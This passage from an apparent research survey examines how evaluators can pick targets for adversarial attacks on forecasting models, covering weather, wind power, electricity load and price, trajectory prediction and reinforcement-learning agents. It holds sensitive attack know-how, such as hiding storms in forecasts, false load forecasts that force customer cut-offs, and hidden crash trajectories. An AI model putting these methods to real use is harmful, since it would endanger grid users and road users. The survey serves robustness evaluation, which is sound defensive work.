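A large set of test cases can also have little variety. All 4,800 temperature targets for North America have the same shape, a single bump or dip near the middle of the forecast. The five repetitions differ only in the size of the shift, which is between 9 and 10 K, so the set is close to 960 tests repeated five times. FABLE's average error inside the target area varied by only about 0.2% between repetitions, so the average is precise for this kind of target but provides no information about other kinds.

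Evaluators could get more variety by drawing the settings at random from wide ranges and discarding any target that fails the range, ramp or weather checks. They could also add rules that the formula can't express with fixed settings, such as moving the whole forecast two hours earlier, which keeps the original ramps.

A target produced by a rule can be more accurate than the clean forecast, as the targets in *Fre-CW* could. Applying each change in both directions ensures that at least one of the two targets is less accurate, provided that neither needs clipping. Suppose the clean forecast is wrong by e at some step, and the two targets add and subtract c. Their squared errors are (e + c)² and (e − c)², which average e² + c². Over all steps, at least one target's mean squared error therefore exceeds the clean forecast's by at least the average of c². For a drift of 0.05 over four hours, this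 average is 0.019. The drift results of Zhang and colleagues cover only positive values.

Even with random settings, the target keeps much of the clean forecast's shape. This helps it pass as the model's own output but limits what the rules can produce. If the clean forecast is flat at 20% of capacity, scaling and flipping give other flat curves, and drift gives a straight line. The rules would produce a sudden fall like the one that hit the German fleet in March 2014 only if someone had written that shape into c(τ).

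## Can recorded data or a generative model supply targets?

The German wind fleet's records include the fall of March 2014, so an evaluator can copy that shape as a target instead of writing a rule. Past data can also show how large a change must be to count as extreme. Researchers have used weather data in both ways to attack forecasting models. A generative model, which learns from past data to produce new examples, could in principle add curves that the records lack.

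### Thresholds from climate records

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck generated goals for attacks on GenCast to find out whether an attacker could make the model forecast extreme weather almost anywhere.

1. For each place and day of the year, average the recorded values of a weather variable over all years. This gives the expected value.
2. For each place and year, find the largest gap between the actual and the expected value.
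3. Take the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima, and average it over all points on the map. This gives one threshold each for wind speed, temperature and rainfall over 12 hours.
4. Draw 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random time in 2022 for each.
5. At each site and time, attack the forecast to push each of the three variables past its threshold.

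The thresholds are the 99th percentile of yearly maxima, a level that a typical place exceeds in only about one year in 100. This is stricter than the description by Imgrund and colleagues, who say the thresholds mark the top 1% of measurements at each location. With two values a day, a place would exceed that level about seven times a year.

Averaging over the whole map also makes the thresholds less realistic for individual cities. Suez, in a desert, has the same rainfall threshold as Ho Chi Minh City, which has a monsoon. An evaluator could avoid this by keeping a separate threshold for each place.

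The attacker in this study controls one of about 100 weather satellites and alters the data two days before the target time. The budget limits the added noise to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. This error is the gap between a short-range forecast and the weather map that meteorologists later assemble from observations. The table gives the average results.

| Variable | Noise needed to reach the threshold | Increase in the forecast at 0.25% noise |
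|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rainfall over 12 hours | Less than 0.05% | 221 mm |

GenCast is a diffusion model. Two earlier attacks on diffusion models never reached the wind or rainfall threshold within the budget, so an evaluator who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that these goals could not be reached.

A threshold alone does not define a target, as the last column shows. The attack pushes the variable as high as it can, and the threshold only determines whether the result counts as a success. The attack is semi-targeted because it has a lower bound but no upper bound. Few forecasters would believe a temperature 24.6 °C higher than the model predicts without the attack. An evaluator could add an upper bound, such as the highest value on record for that place and month, or aim for a value just above the threshold.

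Sites further from the equator needed more noise, although the amount stayed within the budget even in the most resistant areas. Imgrund and colleagues suspect that the map's grid is the cause, because its points are far apart near the equator and close together near the poles. Using the same thresholds worldwide may also contribute. An amount of rain that would be extraordinary in Leipzig is less unusual in the tropics, so the model may need less noise to predict it there.

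### Hiding a cyclone, a heatwave and a hurricane

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real events, which they chose by hand. They altered the data two and a half days before each event peaked, using the full noise budget.

For Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in May 2020, the goal was to minimize the forecast rain in the storm's path. The attacked forecast showed no rain there. In the earlier forecast steps, the storm released its rain over the ocean and weakened before reaching land, which is a believable way for a cyclone to end.

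For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, an attack lowered the forecast wind speed near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast. The whole storm moved to the new location, including the low pressure at its centre, although the attack targeted only wind speeds. A target that specifies two wind speeds can therefore be enough to produce a consistent weather map, because the model generates the other values.

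The attack on the forecast for the 2006 European heatwave targeted only the eastern part of the heatwave, but it also removed the extreme temperatures from neighbouring areas. Around the North Sea, the forecast fell to between 5 and 10 °C, which is unnaturally mild for a heatwave. The attack had minimised the temperature without setting a value at which to stop. Imgrund and colleagues point out that an attacker could prevent this by specifying a target temperature.

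The same climate records could supply that temperature. Using the average for each place and day as the target would make the heatwave look like an ordinary summer day. This would take no extra work, because the researchers had already calculated those averages for their thresholds.

### A whole weather map as a target

*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a complete weather map as its target. Its attack, WAAPO, changes the input to FourCastNet, a model that forecasts 20 weather variables at 721 × 1,440 points around the world. For the 24-hour forecast, the target is the weather at hour 120. The map contains almost 21 million values, too many to draw by hand, but changing the date supplies all of them.

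Hours 24 and 120 are exactly four days apart, so the target has the right time of day as well as the right season. A gap of three and a half days would have put night-time temperatures in the afternoon.

Arif and colleagues describe the target as "conditions" in one place and as a forecast in another. Recorded weather is certain to be physically possible, whereas a map that FourCastNet predicted for hour 120 might not be. However, the model can output the predicted map from at least one input, because it has already done so. A real attacker would have to use a forecast, because nobody has measured the weather four days ahead.

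With no limit on the changes to the input, the attack brought the temperature forecast closer to the target than to the actual weather at hour 24. The result was similar when the attack changed only the temperatures near the ground. When it changed only those over South America, the forecast there shifted but did not match the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model mixes information from neighbouring places, which dilutes a local change. They tested a single starting date and show the results as maps, without giving the distance to the target before and after the attack, so the experiment demonstrates the method without measuring how well it works.

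A later map may also be a poor target for a particular day. If the weather is settled, conditions four days later may be almost the same as tomorrow's, so an attack that reached the target would do little harm. If a storm is still in the mid-Atlantic, a map that puts it over Germany tomorrow would be hard to believe. An evaluator who wants believable targets needs to choose the date according to the weather.

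### Curves from similar past days

Weather forecasters already have a method for finding suitable dates, called the analog ensemble. *Probabilistic Forecasting using Deep Generative Models* (2019) describes how the forecaster finds past forecasts that closely resemble the current one, looks up what happened after each, and groups those outcomes into a range of possibilities for today. *A novel application of an analog ensemble for short-term wind power forecasting* applies the method to wind power, with past power measurements as the outcomes.

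An evaluator can turn this into a target generator.

1. Collect past weather forecasts together with the power output that followed. Leave out the test day, because its outcome is the correct forecast and not an adversarial target.
2. Rank the past days by how similar their weather forecasts are to the test day's, and keep the closest, perhaps 50.
3. Take the power curves from those days as candidates.
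4. Discard the candidates that are very close to the clean forecast, since an attack would have almost nothing to do.
5. Discard those that don't follow on from the current power output.

The usual measure of similarity is a weighted distance:

distance = Σᵥ (wᵥ / σᵥ) · √( Σₕ (Fᵥₕ − Pᵥₕ)² )

Here Fᵥₕ is today's forecast of weather variable v for hour h, and Pᵥₕ is the corresponding value in the past forecast. Dividing by σᵥ, the variable's standard deviation, makes wind speeds and temperatures comparable. The weight wᵥ determines how much each variable contributes to the measure. This measure works best only if someone already knows which variables to use and how to weight them, as *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting* (2021) notes. The paper replaces it with a measure that a model learns from data.

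Suppose the clean forecast for a wind farm over four hours is (0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.50), and the evaluator wants targets at least 0.05 away from it on average. The table shows four invented outcomes from days with similar weather forecasts.

| Past day | Power output | Average distance from the clean forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.42, 0.48, 0.57, 0.52) | 0.02 | Too close |
| B | (0.30, 0.36, 0.45, 0.55) | 0.11 | Target: the wind picks up late |
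| C | (0.50, 0.60, 0.52, 0.43) | 0.09 | Target: the wind peaks early |
| D | (0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.27) | 0.23 | Target: the wind stays weak |

A scaling rule could produce something close to day D, but not the changes in timing on days B and C. Nobody has to think of these possibilities in advance, because similar forecasts have gone wrong in these ways before.

Testing whether a target follows on from the current output matters more as the day goes on. *Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions* (2026) uses similar past days to update wind and solar forecasts during the day. By noon, the previous day's forecast has half its original weight in the choice of similar days. By 6 pm, it no longer influences the updated curve, which depends only on the similar days. An evaluator who attacks an afternoon forecast should likewise give the morning's measurements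 more weight than the previous day's forecast.

Each of these curves could plausibly have happened, so a forecast that matches one is about as wrong as an ordinary forecast can be. But an attacker could cause such an error whenever it would benefit them.

### What the records lack

The method needs many past days to choose from. Five years of data contain 1,826 days. If the evaluator keeps only the tenth of days with the closest wind speed, about 183 remain. Applying the same filter to wind direction leaves about 18, and adding air pressure leaves about two, assuming the three vary independently. Evaluators who want more matches therefore have to accept looser ones.

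The lack of good matches also biases the predictions on unusual days. *Predicting rare events of solar power production with the analog ensemble* gives the examples of extremely cloudy days and clear days with very little dust or haze. *Improving the analog ensemble wind speed forecasts for rare events* reports that the method underestimates high wind speeds, particularly when the record is short.

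This bias would carry over to the targets. If the weather service predicts the strongest wind in ten years, every past day in the record had a weaker forecast, and most had less wind. Nearly all the candidates would show less power than the clean forecast, so the evaluator would test an attacker's ability to hide the storm but not to exaggerate it.

A wide range of candidates can also be misleading. In an example from *Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions*, the past days selected for an unusual day had no common trend, so the range of possible outcomes widened. This is sensible for a forecast because it reflects real uncertainty, but if the curves are used as targets, some may come from days that had little in common with the test day.

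Records also contain events unrelated to the weather. When engineers shut down a wind farm for repairs on a windy day, its recorded output is zero. That curve is far enough from the clean forecast to pass the test that removes similar curves, but an operator who knows that the turbines are running won't believe it. Evaluators should remove such days before they search for matches.

One remedy for a short record is to search a simulated one, such as the series for Ireland's wind fleet that goes back to 1940. It contains far more winter storms than the fleet's own measurements, but it is still limited to weather that occurred in those 84 years.

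### Sampling curves from a generative model

A conditional generative model learns which outcomes tend to occur in a given context. For wind power, the context might be the weather forecast and the latest power output, and the outcome is the power curve that follows. After training, the model can produce any number of different curves for the same context.

Energy researchers call such curves scenarios, and grid planners use them to prepare for a range of possible conditions. Researchers have built many scenario generators, mostly with two types of model.

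A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that compete during training. The generator G turns random numbers z and the context c into a curve. The discriminator D sees real and generated curves and estimates the probability that each is real. Training solves

min over G, max over D:  E[log D(y, c)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z, c), c))]

where y is a real curve and E is an average over many examples. The discriminator tries to make this value large by recognising the fakes, and the generator tries to make it small by producing curves that pass as real. The word "adversarial" refers to this competition and has nothing to do with attacks on a forecasting model.

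A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to real curves, using the context to help recover the originals. To create a new curve, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. Different starting noise leads to a different curve.

An evaluator could use either type to generate targets in four steps:

1. **Train** the model on past power curves and the weather forecasts that preceded them.
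2. **Sample** perhaps 1,000 curves for the test day's weather forecast.
3. **Filter** out curves that are impossible or too close to the clean forecast.
4. **Cluster** the rest into groups of similar curves, and keep one curve from each group.

Published scenario generators already do much of this. *Constrained Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Representative Power Flow Datasets* (2025) describes a diffusion model that generates short-term wind power scenarios from weather conditions, as the first two steps require. *Probabilistic Net Load Forecasting for High-Penetration RES Grids* (2025) does the same for the next day's net load, which is electricity demand minus wind and solar power. *Physics-Aware LLM-Based Probabilistic Wind Power Scenario Generation under Extreme Icing Conditions* (2026) gives an example of filtering. In its scenarios, wind turbines lose power as ice forms on their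 blades, and a final step enforces the turbines' maximum output and ramp limits.

Clustering reduces the number of attacks without losing much variety. The evaluator should keep a real member of each group rather than the group's average, because averaging can smooth out the sudden changes that make these curves worth testing. For example, if one curve jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 in the third hour and another makes the same jump in the fifth, their average rises in two smaller steps, to 0.4 in the third hour and 0.6 in the fifth.

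Some forecasting models could generate their own targets. GenCast starts each forecast from random noise, so it can produce a group of different forecasts, called an ensemble, from the same data. An evaluator could take the member furthest from the median as the target and try to alter the input so that the median matches it. The model has already produced this forecast from the unaltered input, so the target is at least a possible output, even if the median never reaches it.

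No published study appears to have used a generative model to produce output targets for an attack on a regression model. Doing so would combine steps that researchers have tested separately, mainly for planning power grids, and its value for robustness tests is unproven.

### Generators that produce the attack itself

Several papers combine generative models with adversarial attacks, but their generators produce the model's input or the changes to it. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, train a network G that looks at a time series x and outputs the perturbation directly:

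δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

The tanh function keeps each value between −1 and 1, so the perturbation stays within the budget ε. During training, the model under attack remains fixed while G learns to make it choose the wrong class. Once trained, G produces an attack in a single run, whereas methods like PGD need a new gradient calculation in every round.

Baronov and colleagues tested GENADA only on two-class classifiers, where choosing a target is trivial because there is just one wrong answer. They compared it with an iterative gradient attack on nine combinations of dataset and classifier. The better of GENADA's two versions changed more predictions than the gradient attack in three cases and fewer in six.

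A similar network could still help to test many targets if it received the target as a second input. The evaluator would train it once and then try thousands of curves with little computation. Since GENADA was often weaker than the gradient attack, the evaluator would need to retry any target the network missed with PGD before concluding that it was out of reach.

Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, also uses a GAN to create inputs, in this case 99 days of artificial share-price data that resemble real data and mislead a forecasting model. The paper argues against writing target curves at all. It calls it unrealistic for an attacker to create a new curve for each input, and builds the goal into the loss function instead. If m is the slope of the forecast, the loss is

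c · exp(−t·d·m) for a rising forecast (t = 1) or a falling one (t = −1)

c · m² for a flat forecast (t = 0)

where c and d are positive constants. One version of the attack calculates the slope from the first and last day of the forecast, and another fits a straight line to all 20 days. According to Luszczynski, the attacks can double the slope of the forecast.

This avoids the need for a target generator when the attacker cares about a single property, such as whether a share price seems to be rising. But the loss for a rising forecast keeps falling as the slope gets steeper, so only the perturbation budget limits the attack, and it could overshoot like the attack on the heatwave forecast. The objection about effort also applies only to targets written by hand, because a program that retrieves or samples curves can supply a new one for every input.

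*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) looks for physically plausible changes to the current weather that would alter a rain forecast, and distinguishes these from changes that exploit a model's flaws. Here too, the generated data are inputs.

The closest published work to computing a target map is the cyclone attack by Deng and colleagues. To turn a bent storm track into weather maps, they trained a neural network to imitate the program that finds cyclones. They then changed GraphCast's forecast maps step by step until the network detected a storm on the target track. These altered maps served as intermediate targets for the attack on GraphCast's input.

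Deng and colleagues' method uses optimisation rather than sampling from a generative model. It penalises changes far from the original and target tracks, but no part of it has learned what real weather maps look like. When the researchers gave the altered maps directly to the cyclone-finding program, the maps produced 75% of the target tracks, compared with 65% for the full attack through GraphCast. The researchers note that GraphCast may be unable to output some of these maps from any permitted input.

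### Missing extremes

A generative model learns from the same records that limit the search for similar days. It can fill gaps between past events, for example by producing a storm that arrives at 2 pm when the records contain storms at noon and 4 pm. It has much less information about events rarer or more severe than any in the records.

Generators can also miss extremes that the data do contain. *Coherent Load Profile Synthesis with Conditional Diffusion* (2025) compares several models that generate electricity demand curves. A Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a blend of bell curves, matched the overall distribution well but missed both tails. A GAN was even further off on the typical curves for some levels of demand. Neither model received context, so conditional models may do better.

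*An LLM-Enabled Frequency-Aware Flow Diffusion Model for Natural-Language-Guided Power System Scenario Generation* (2026) explains that standard training of diffusion models favours slow trends and smooths out fast fluctuations. A target set from such a model could contain many gentle rises but no steep ramps. The evaluator might then call a forecasting model robust without having tested it on sudden changes.

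GANs are often better at realistic detail, but *Wind Power Scenario Generation based on the Generalized Dynamic Factor Model* (2025) reports that they often fail to reproduce how fluctuations of different speeds are correlated across wind farms. If the generated farms fluctuate too independently, their ups and downs cancel and the total is too smooth. The paper adds a statistical model of these correlations, and the resulting scenarios have realistic ramps.

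Another approach is to tell the generator which features matter. *Optimal trajectory-guided stochastic co-optimization for e-fuel system design and real-time operation* (2026) uses a GAN to generate wind speeds and finds that its standard training objective doesn't guarantee the right distribution for five features that are critical for running a power system. These are the minimum, maximum and average wind speed, and the largest and average fluctuation. It therefore adds a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy:

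MMD = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2·E[k(X, Y)]

X and X′ are generated examples, Y and Y′ are real ones, and k measures how similar two examples are. If the real and generated examples have the same distribution, the average similarity within each group equals the average similarity between the groups, and the penalty is zero. For adversarial targets, an evaluator could make the same comparison using the largest hourly ramp.

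Drawing more samples helps only if the generator gives extreme curves roughly the right probability. If a steep fall has a probability of one in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 100,000 samples to get ten of them. If the generator makes such falls ten times too rare, the evaluator needs about a million, and if it can't produce them, no number of samples is enough.

Generating rare conditions directly is more efficient. The icing model learns only from periods when ice was forming. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, describes GANs that generate extreme scenarios for wind, solar power and demand, including periods with neither wind nor sun. The text-guided diffusion model lets users describe the scenario they want in words. All of these models still need enough examples of the rare condition to learn from.

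Extremes that last for days need to be checked over whole periods as well as single hours. *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (2026) combines a diffusion model with a statistical model of how weather types follow one another. After training on 35 years of data, the combined model generated 80 years of data that accurately reproduced how often energy shortages occur and how long they last. This is encouraging for multi-day targets, but agreement with 35 years of data can't confirm the probability of a shortage that occurs once in 80 years.

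### When faulty curves pass as harmful ones

Filtering for curves that are far from the clean forecast can greatly increase the share of faulty ones. Suppose 1% of the samples are faulty because the generator ignored the weather forecast, and half of these are far from the clean forecast, compared with 2% of the sound samples. From 10,000 samples, the evaluator would keep 50 faulty curves and 198 sound ones, so about 20% of the target set would be faulty.

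Range and ramp checks might not catch these curves, and a likelihood from the same generator could contain the same mistake.

Unrealistic targets can make a forecasting model look more or less robust than it is. If the model can't output the target curve, the attack fails and the evaluator counts the failure as robustness. If the attack succeeds, the evaluator counts a weakness that may be useless to an attacker, because the operator would reject the forecast.

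The evaluator can check each generated target by looking for a similar outcome among recorded days with comparable weather. If there is one, the evaluator can use the recorded curve or keep the generated one, which may fit the test day more closely. Otherwise, the target could be a valuable new case or an error, and someone who knows the application should look at it. After clustering, that person might have to examine only 20 curves instead of 1,000.

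Steering a generator towards harmful curves makes this check more important. An evaluator could reward the generator during training for producing sudden falls in wind power, much as Luszczynski rewarded a GAN for misleading a share-price model. Luszczynski gradually raised the weight on the reward from 0.25 to 0.35 over five rounds of training, and raising it too far made the artificial data unrealistic.

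## Can targets be derived from the damage they do to a decision?

An evaluator who rewards a target generator for producing sudden falls in wind power is assuming that those falls are what harm the user. If the evaluator knows how the user acts on a forecast, they can instead calculate the harm and choose the plausible target that causes the most harm.

### A producer that sells its forecast

Suppose a wind farm sells its output for a particular hour one day ahead, and always sells exactly the amount its model forecasts. Each MWh of shortfall costs it €60, and each MWh of surplus costs it €15. It produces 50 MWh in that hour.

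An attack that moves the forecast to 70 MWh leaves the producer 20 MWh short, which costs 20 × €60 = €1,200. An attack that moves it to 30 MWh leaves a surplus of 20 MWh, which costs 20 × €15 = €300. Both forecasts are wrong by 20 MWh, so they get the same score on a measure of forecast error, although the first costs four times as much.

The range of plausible targets also affects which one is worst. If the producer would believe any forecast between 20 and 60 MWh, the highest target costs €600 and the lowest costs €450, even though it is three times as far from the truth. If the range extends down to zero, the lowest target becomes the worst, at €750.

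The evaluator also needs to know how the producer uses the forecast. A cautious producer might sell 10 MWh less than the model predicts. The target of 70 MWh would then cost only €600, and the target of 30 MWh would cost €450. Some caution makes sense at these prices, because the average cost is lowest when the producer sells an amount that the farm has only a 20% chance of falling short of (15 / (15 + 60) = 0.2).

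### The two-level problem

Let C(a, y) be the decision cost when the user takes action a and the true outcome is y. A user who trusts a forecast t picks the action that would be cheapest if t were correct:

a\*(t) = the action a that minimises C(a, t)

The evaluator then looks for the target that makes this action as expensive as possible under the true outcome:

maximise C(a\*(t), y) over all plausible targets t

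This is a two-level, or bilevel, problem because the evaluator's maximisation contains the user's minimisation. For the producer who sells the forecast, a\*(t) = t and

C(a, y) = 60 · max(a − y, 0) + 15 · max(y − a, 0)

Many researchers subtract C(a\*(y), y), the cost of the best action in hindsight, and call the difference regret. This term doesn't depend on t, so subtracting it doesn't change which target ranks highest.

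Because y comes from past data, the result is a worst case that assumes the attacker already knows the outcome. To imitate a real attacker, the evaluator can replace y with the clean forecast, as in an untargeted attack, or average the cost over several likely outcomes.

The attacker may also want something other than the user's loss. The attacker's gain then replaces C in the maximisation, while the user still minimises C. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) describes an attacker who tampers with the reported capacity of power lines to overload them, while the grid operator looks for the cheapest way to meet demand.

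The simplest way to solve a two-level problem is to try a list of candidates. The evaluator takes perhaps 1,000 plausible curves from rules, past records or a generative model, works out what the user would do with each, and keeps the curve that does the most damage. This requires 1,000 runs of the user's planning software and can miss worse targets that aren't on the list.

If the user's costs and limits are all linear, the evaluator can replace the user's minimisation with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which its solution must satisfy. One of these conditions is that, for each limit, the user either reaches it exactly or would gain nothing from relaxing it. A yes-or-no variable for each limit records which case holds. The two levels then become a single problem that standard software can solve. The power line attack was solved this way.

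### False forecasts of electricity demand

Grid operators decide a day ahead which power stations to switch on, based on a forecast of electricity demand, or load. The next day, they adjust the stations' output to match actual demand. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, studied attacks that alter the temperature forecasts a demand model takes as input. They used Swiss demand data and a simplified grid with seven generators.

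Changing the temperatures by at most 4 °F (2.2 °C) raised the average error of three neural networks from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%. The consequences depended on the direction of the error:

- When the attack raised the forecast, the operator switched on more generators than necessary. With large temperature changes, the extra cost on some days was four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000, or roughly a fifth of a normal day's total.
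- When the attack lowered the forecast, the operator switched on too few. In ten weeks of tests, the operator had to cut off some customers on 27% to 31% of days, depending on the attack method. On 86% to 90% of days, the generators could not keep up with a rise or fall in demand.

These attacks push the forecast for every hour as far as possible in the same direction, so they are not targeted. The paper suggests more specific goals, such as moving the daily peak to a different time or flattening a steep rise. On one test day, the attacked forecast flattened the early-morning rise in demand, and the scheduled generators couldn't keep up with the actual rise. A target that is wrong only in those few hours might do the same damage with a much smaller total error.

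Later that year, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, moved to a grid with 14 connection points and separate demand forecasts. The attacker now must choose which forecasts to alter and in which direction. The operator uses the false forecasts to decide which generators to switch on, then decides how to meet the real demand with them at the lowest cost. These two decisions add a third level to the problem. Because the first consists of yes-or-no choices, the researchers considered the full problem too hard to solve exactly and used a step-by-step search.

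1. Find the power lines and generators that are closest to their limits, and pick the most vulnerable demand forecast near them.
2. Compute one attack that raises this forecast and another that lowers it.
3. Run the operator's planning software with each, and keep the attack that is more likely to change the generator schedule.
4. Repeat with another forecast until the schedule changes or the attacker has altered as many forecasts as allowed.

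With accurate forecasts, the operator never had to cut off customers. An attacker who knew the grid's layout and could change temperatures by 5 °F (2.8 °C) forced the operator to cut customers off on more than 100 of 122 test days. Altering a single forecast was enough on more than 40 days. The search stops as soon as the schedule changes, so it finds a harmful combination but not necessarily the most harmful one.

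More recent work still tends to measure the damage after the attack instead of using it to choose a target. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) examine how operators reconnect customers after a blackout. Their attack alters a few weather inputs to make the demand forecast as wrong as possible. They then simulate the restoration plan based on that forecast, using the actual demand. On a standard test grid with 123 connection points, the attack made some stages of the restoration impossible to carry out. An evaluator could run the same simulation before the attack to find which false forecasts would do the most damage, and use those as targets.

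### When a smaller error costs more

Kortmann and Cramer compared an untargeted attack with a target that they designed to mislead a particular decision. Their electricity price forecasts go to factories that can save money by producing more when power is cheap and storing the product. The target, which they call a mirror, turns the day's price forecast upside down around its mean m and triples the swings:

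target = m − 3 · (forecast − m)

For a forecast of €60, €70, €90 and €80 per MWh over four hours, the mean is €75. The target is €120, €90, €30 and €60, so the most expensive hour in the forecast is the cheapest in the target.

In tests on German prices from November 2024, the untargeted attack changed the forecasts two to three times as much as the mirror attack but did far less damage. At the largest limit tested, where each input could change by up to half a standard deviation, the mirror attack eliminated an example factory's savings, while the untargeted attack left more than 70% of them.

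The untargeted attack tended to move all the day's prices up or down together. Because the factory has to make a fixed amount of product each day, adding €20 to every hour's price adds the same amount to the cost of every possible schedule, and the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest. To cause harm, an attack has to change the price differences between hours.

The next table shows the mirror attack's effect on four types of electrolysis plant. The savings are relative to running at a constant rate all month.

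| Plant | Savings without an attack | Extra cost at a budget of 0.1 | Extra cost at a budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

Kortmann and Cramer consider 0.1 the largest budget at which a person might overlook the changes to the input. At that budget, no plant lost more than 7% of its savings. At a budget of 0.5, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices.

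The mirror target is still a simple rule, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that more sophisticated designs could cause larger losses. They recommend designing the attack to account for the sensitivity of the user's planning problem.

Suppose a factory has to run for one of the four hours above. It picks the first hour, at €60, based on the original forecast. If that forecast is accurate, the worst choice is the third hour, at €90. The mirror target leads to that choice, but so does a target of €60, €70, €59 and €80. The mirror target differs from the forecast by an average of €40 per hour, while the second target differs by less than €8. Once evaluators know which action would be most harmful, they can look for the most believable forecast that leads to it.

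Such a target leaves little room for error. If the attack lowers the third price only to €61, the factory still picks the first hour and loses nothing. A target of €50 instead of €59 would leave some margin.

### Models that feed an optimiser

The factory is an example of a predict-then-optimise system, in which a model predicts unknown quantities and an optimisation program turns the predictions into a decision. Developers usually train the model to minimise its prediction error. In decision-focused learning, they train it to minimise regret, because, as *Gen-DFL* (2025) points out, a smaller prediction error does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

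An attacker faces the same choice between error and regret. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) tested both kinds of attack on models from ten decision-focused training methods, but only the error attack on a conventionally trained model. The three tasks were finding the lowest-cost route across a map, choosing investments, and selecting the most valuable half-hours of a day without exceeding a capacity limit. The last task is a version of the knapsack problem and used data from the Irish electricity market.

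On the knapsack task, the two attacks gave opposite robustness rankings. The models that made the best decisions before an attack were the most robust when the attack maximised prediction error and the least robust when it maximised regret. These models often predicted the values badly but still chose the right half-hours, so an attack on the values alone did little harm. On the other two tasks, the models generally withstood both attacks.

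The reversal suggests that a test based on prediction error can favour the wrong model, but the evidence has a weakness. A small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision and its regret unchanged, as when the third price in the factory example falls from €90 to €89, so the gradient of regret is usually zero. To get a usable gradient, Farhat replaced regret with the smoothed approximation each model's developers had used to train it. The attack therefore differed from model to model, and some models may have looked robust only because their approximation gave the attack poor directions. Farhat also used a single gradient step, which is a weaker attack than PGD.

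### A safe prediction before a crash

In all these examples, the attacker changes the forecast while the outcome stays the same. An attacker who drives a car can also change the outcome, because the other vehicles are forecasting where that car will go.

Hagenus (2024), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses this to hide a crash. In the test scenario, a person turns left at an intersection as a self-driving car approaches at constant speed. A model called Trajectron++ observes the turning car for 1.2 seconds and predicts its path for the next 1.2 seconds. The attack alters the turning car's path in both periods, with three aims:

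- The altered future path should come as close as possible to the self-driving car.
- The model's prediction should stay close to its original, safe prediction.
- The observed path should stay within 0.9 m of the original.

The adversarial target here is the clean forecast, which is normally harmless but becomes dangerous because the attacker has changed what happens next. The idea of holding the prediction near a chosen path comes from Tan and colleagues' earlier attack on trajectory predictors.

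With limits on acceleration and steering, the altered path led to a collision in 72% of cases, while the predictions stayed close to the clean ones. The observed path's maximum deviation from the original averaged only 5 to 7 cm.

When Hagenus removed those limits and let the attack move each position freely, the collision rate was almost the same, at 74%. But the observed paths now required an average acceleration of 36 to 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration due to gravity. In one example Hagenus examined closely, a single point of the future path jumped onto the self-driving car. An evaluator looking only at the collision rate would not notice that these crashes were physically impossible.

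Even the realistic crashes do not necessarily reveal a flaw in the model. If a driver behaves normally for 1.2 seconds and then steers into another car, the observed path may contain no warning that any model could have used. An evaluator could check this by combining the original observed path with a new future path that leads to a crash. If that works as often, the shift of a few centimetres made no difference. The 72% figure also doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, because Hagenus selected moments when the two cars were likely to interact.

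### Learning which targets do damage

When a user makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the next, the most harmful target may be one that does little damage at first but leads to trouble later. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that learns such targets by trial and error. It attacks reinforcement learning agents, which learn to choose actions that earn a high total reward, by slightly altering what they observe at each step.

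The method is called PA-AD, for policy adversarial actor director, and divides the work between two components.

1. The director receives the current situation and proposes how the agent's behaviour should change. For a robot with continuous controls, it proposes a specific action.
2. The actor searches for an altered observation, within the perturbation budget, that brings the agent's action as close as possible to the proposal.
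3. The agent acts and earns a reward. The director receives the same reward with the sign reversed, and so learns which proposals do the most damage over time.

A robot controller that turns observations into continuous control values is a regression model. The actor therefore carries out a targeted attack on a regression model, and the director generates the targets. Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director leads to the most damaging attack within the budget if the actor solves its own problem exactly. In practice, both only approximate the best solution.

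The table shows the average reward of four simulated robots. The second attack changes the robot's behaviour as much as possible, whatever the consequences. The third, SA-RL, uses no target and learns which changes to the observation reduce the reward.

| Robot | Inputs | No attack | Largest change in behaviour | Direct attack (SA-RL) | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 636 | 160 |
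| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |

Of the three attacks, changing the behaviour as much as possible did the least damage on every robot. PA-AD did more damage than the direct attack on every robot except HalfCheetah, and its lead was largest on Ant, which has the most inputs.

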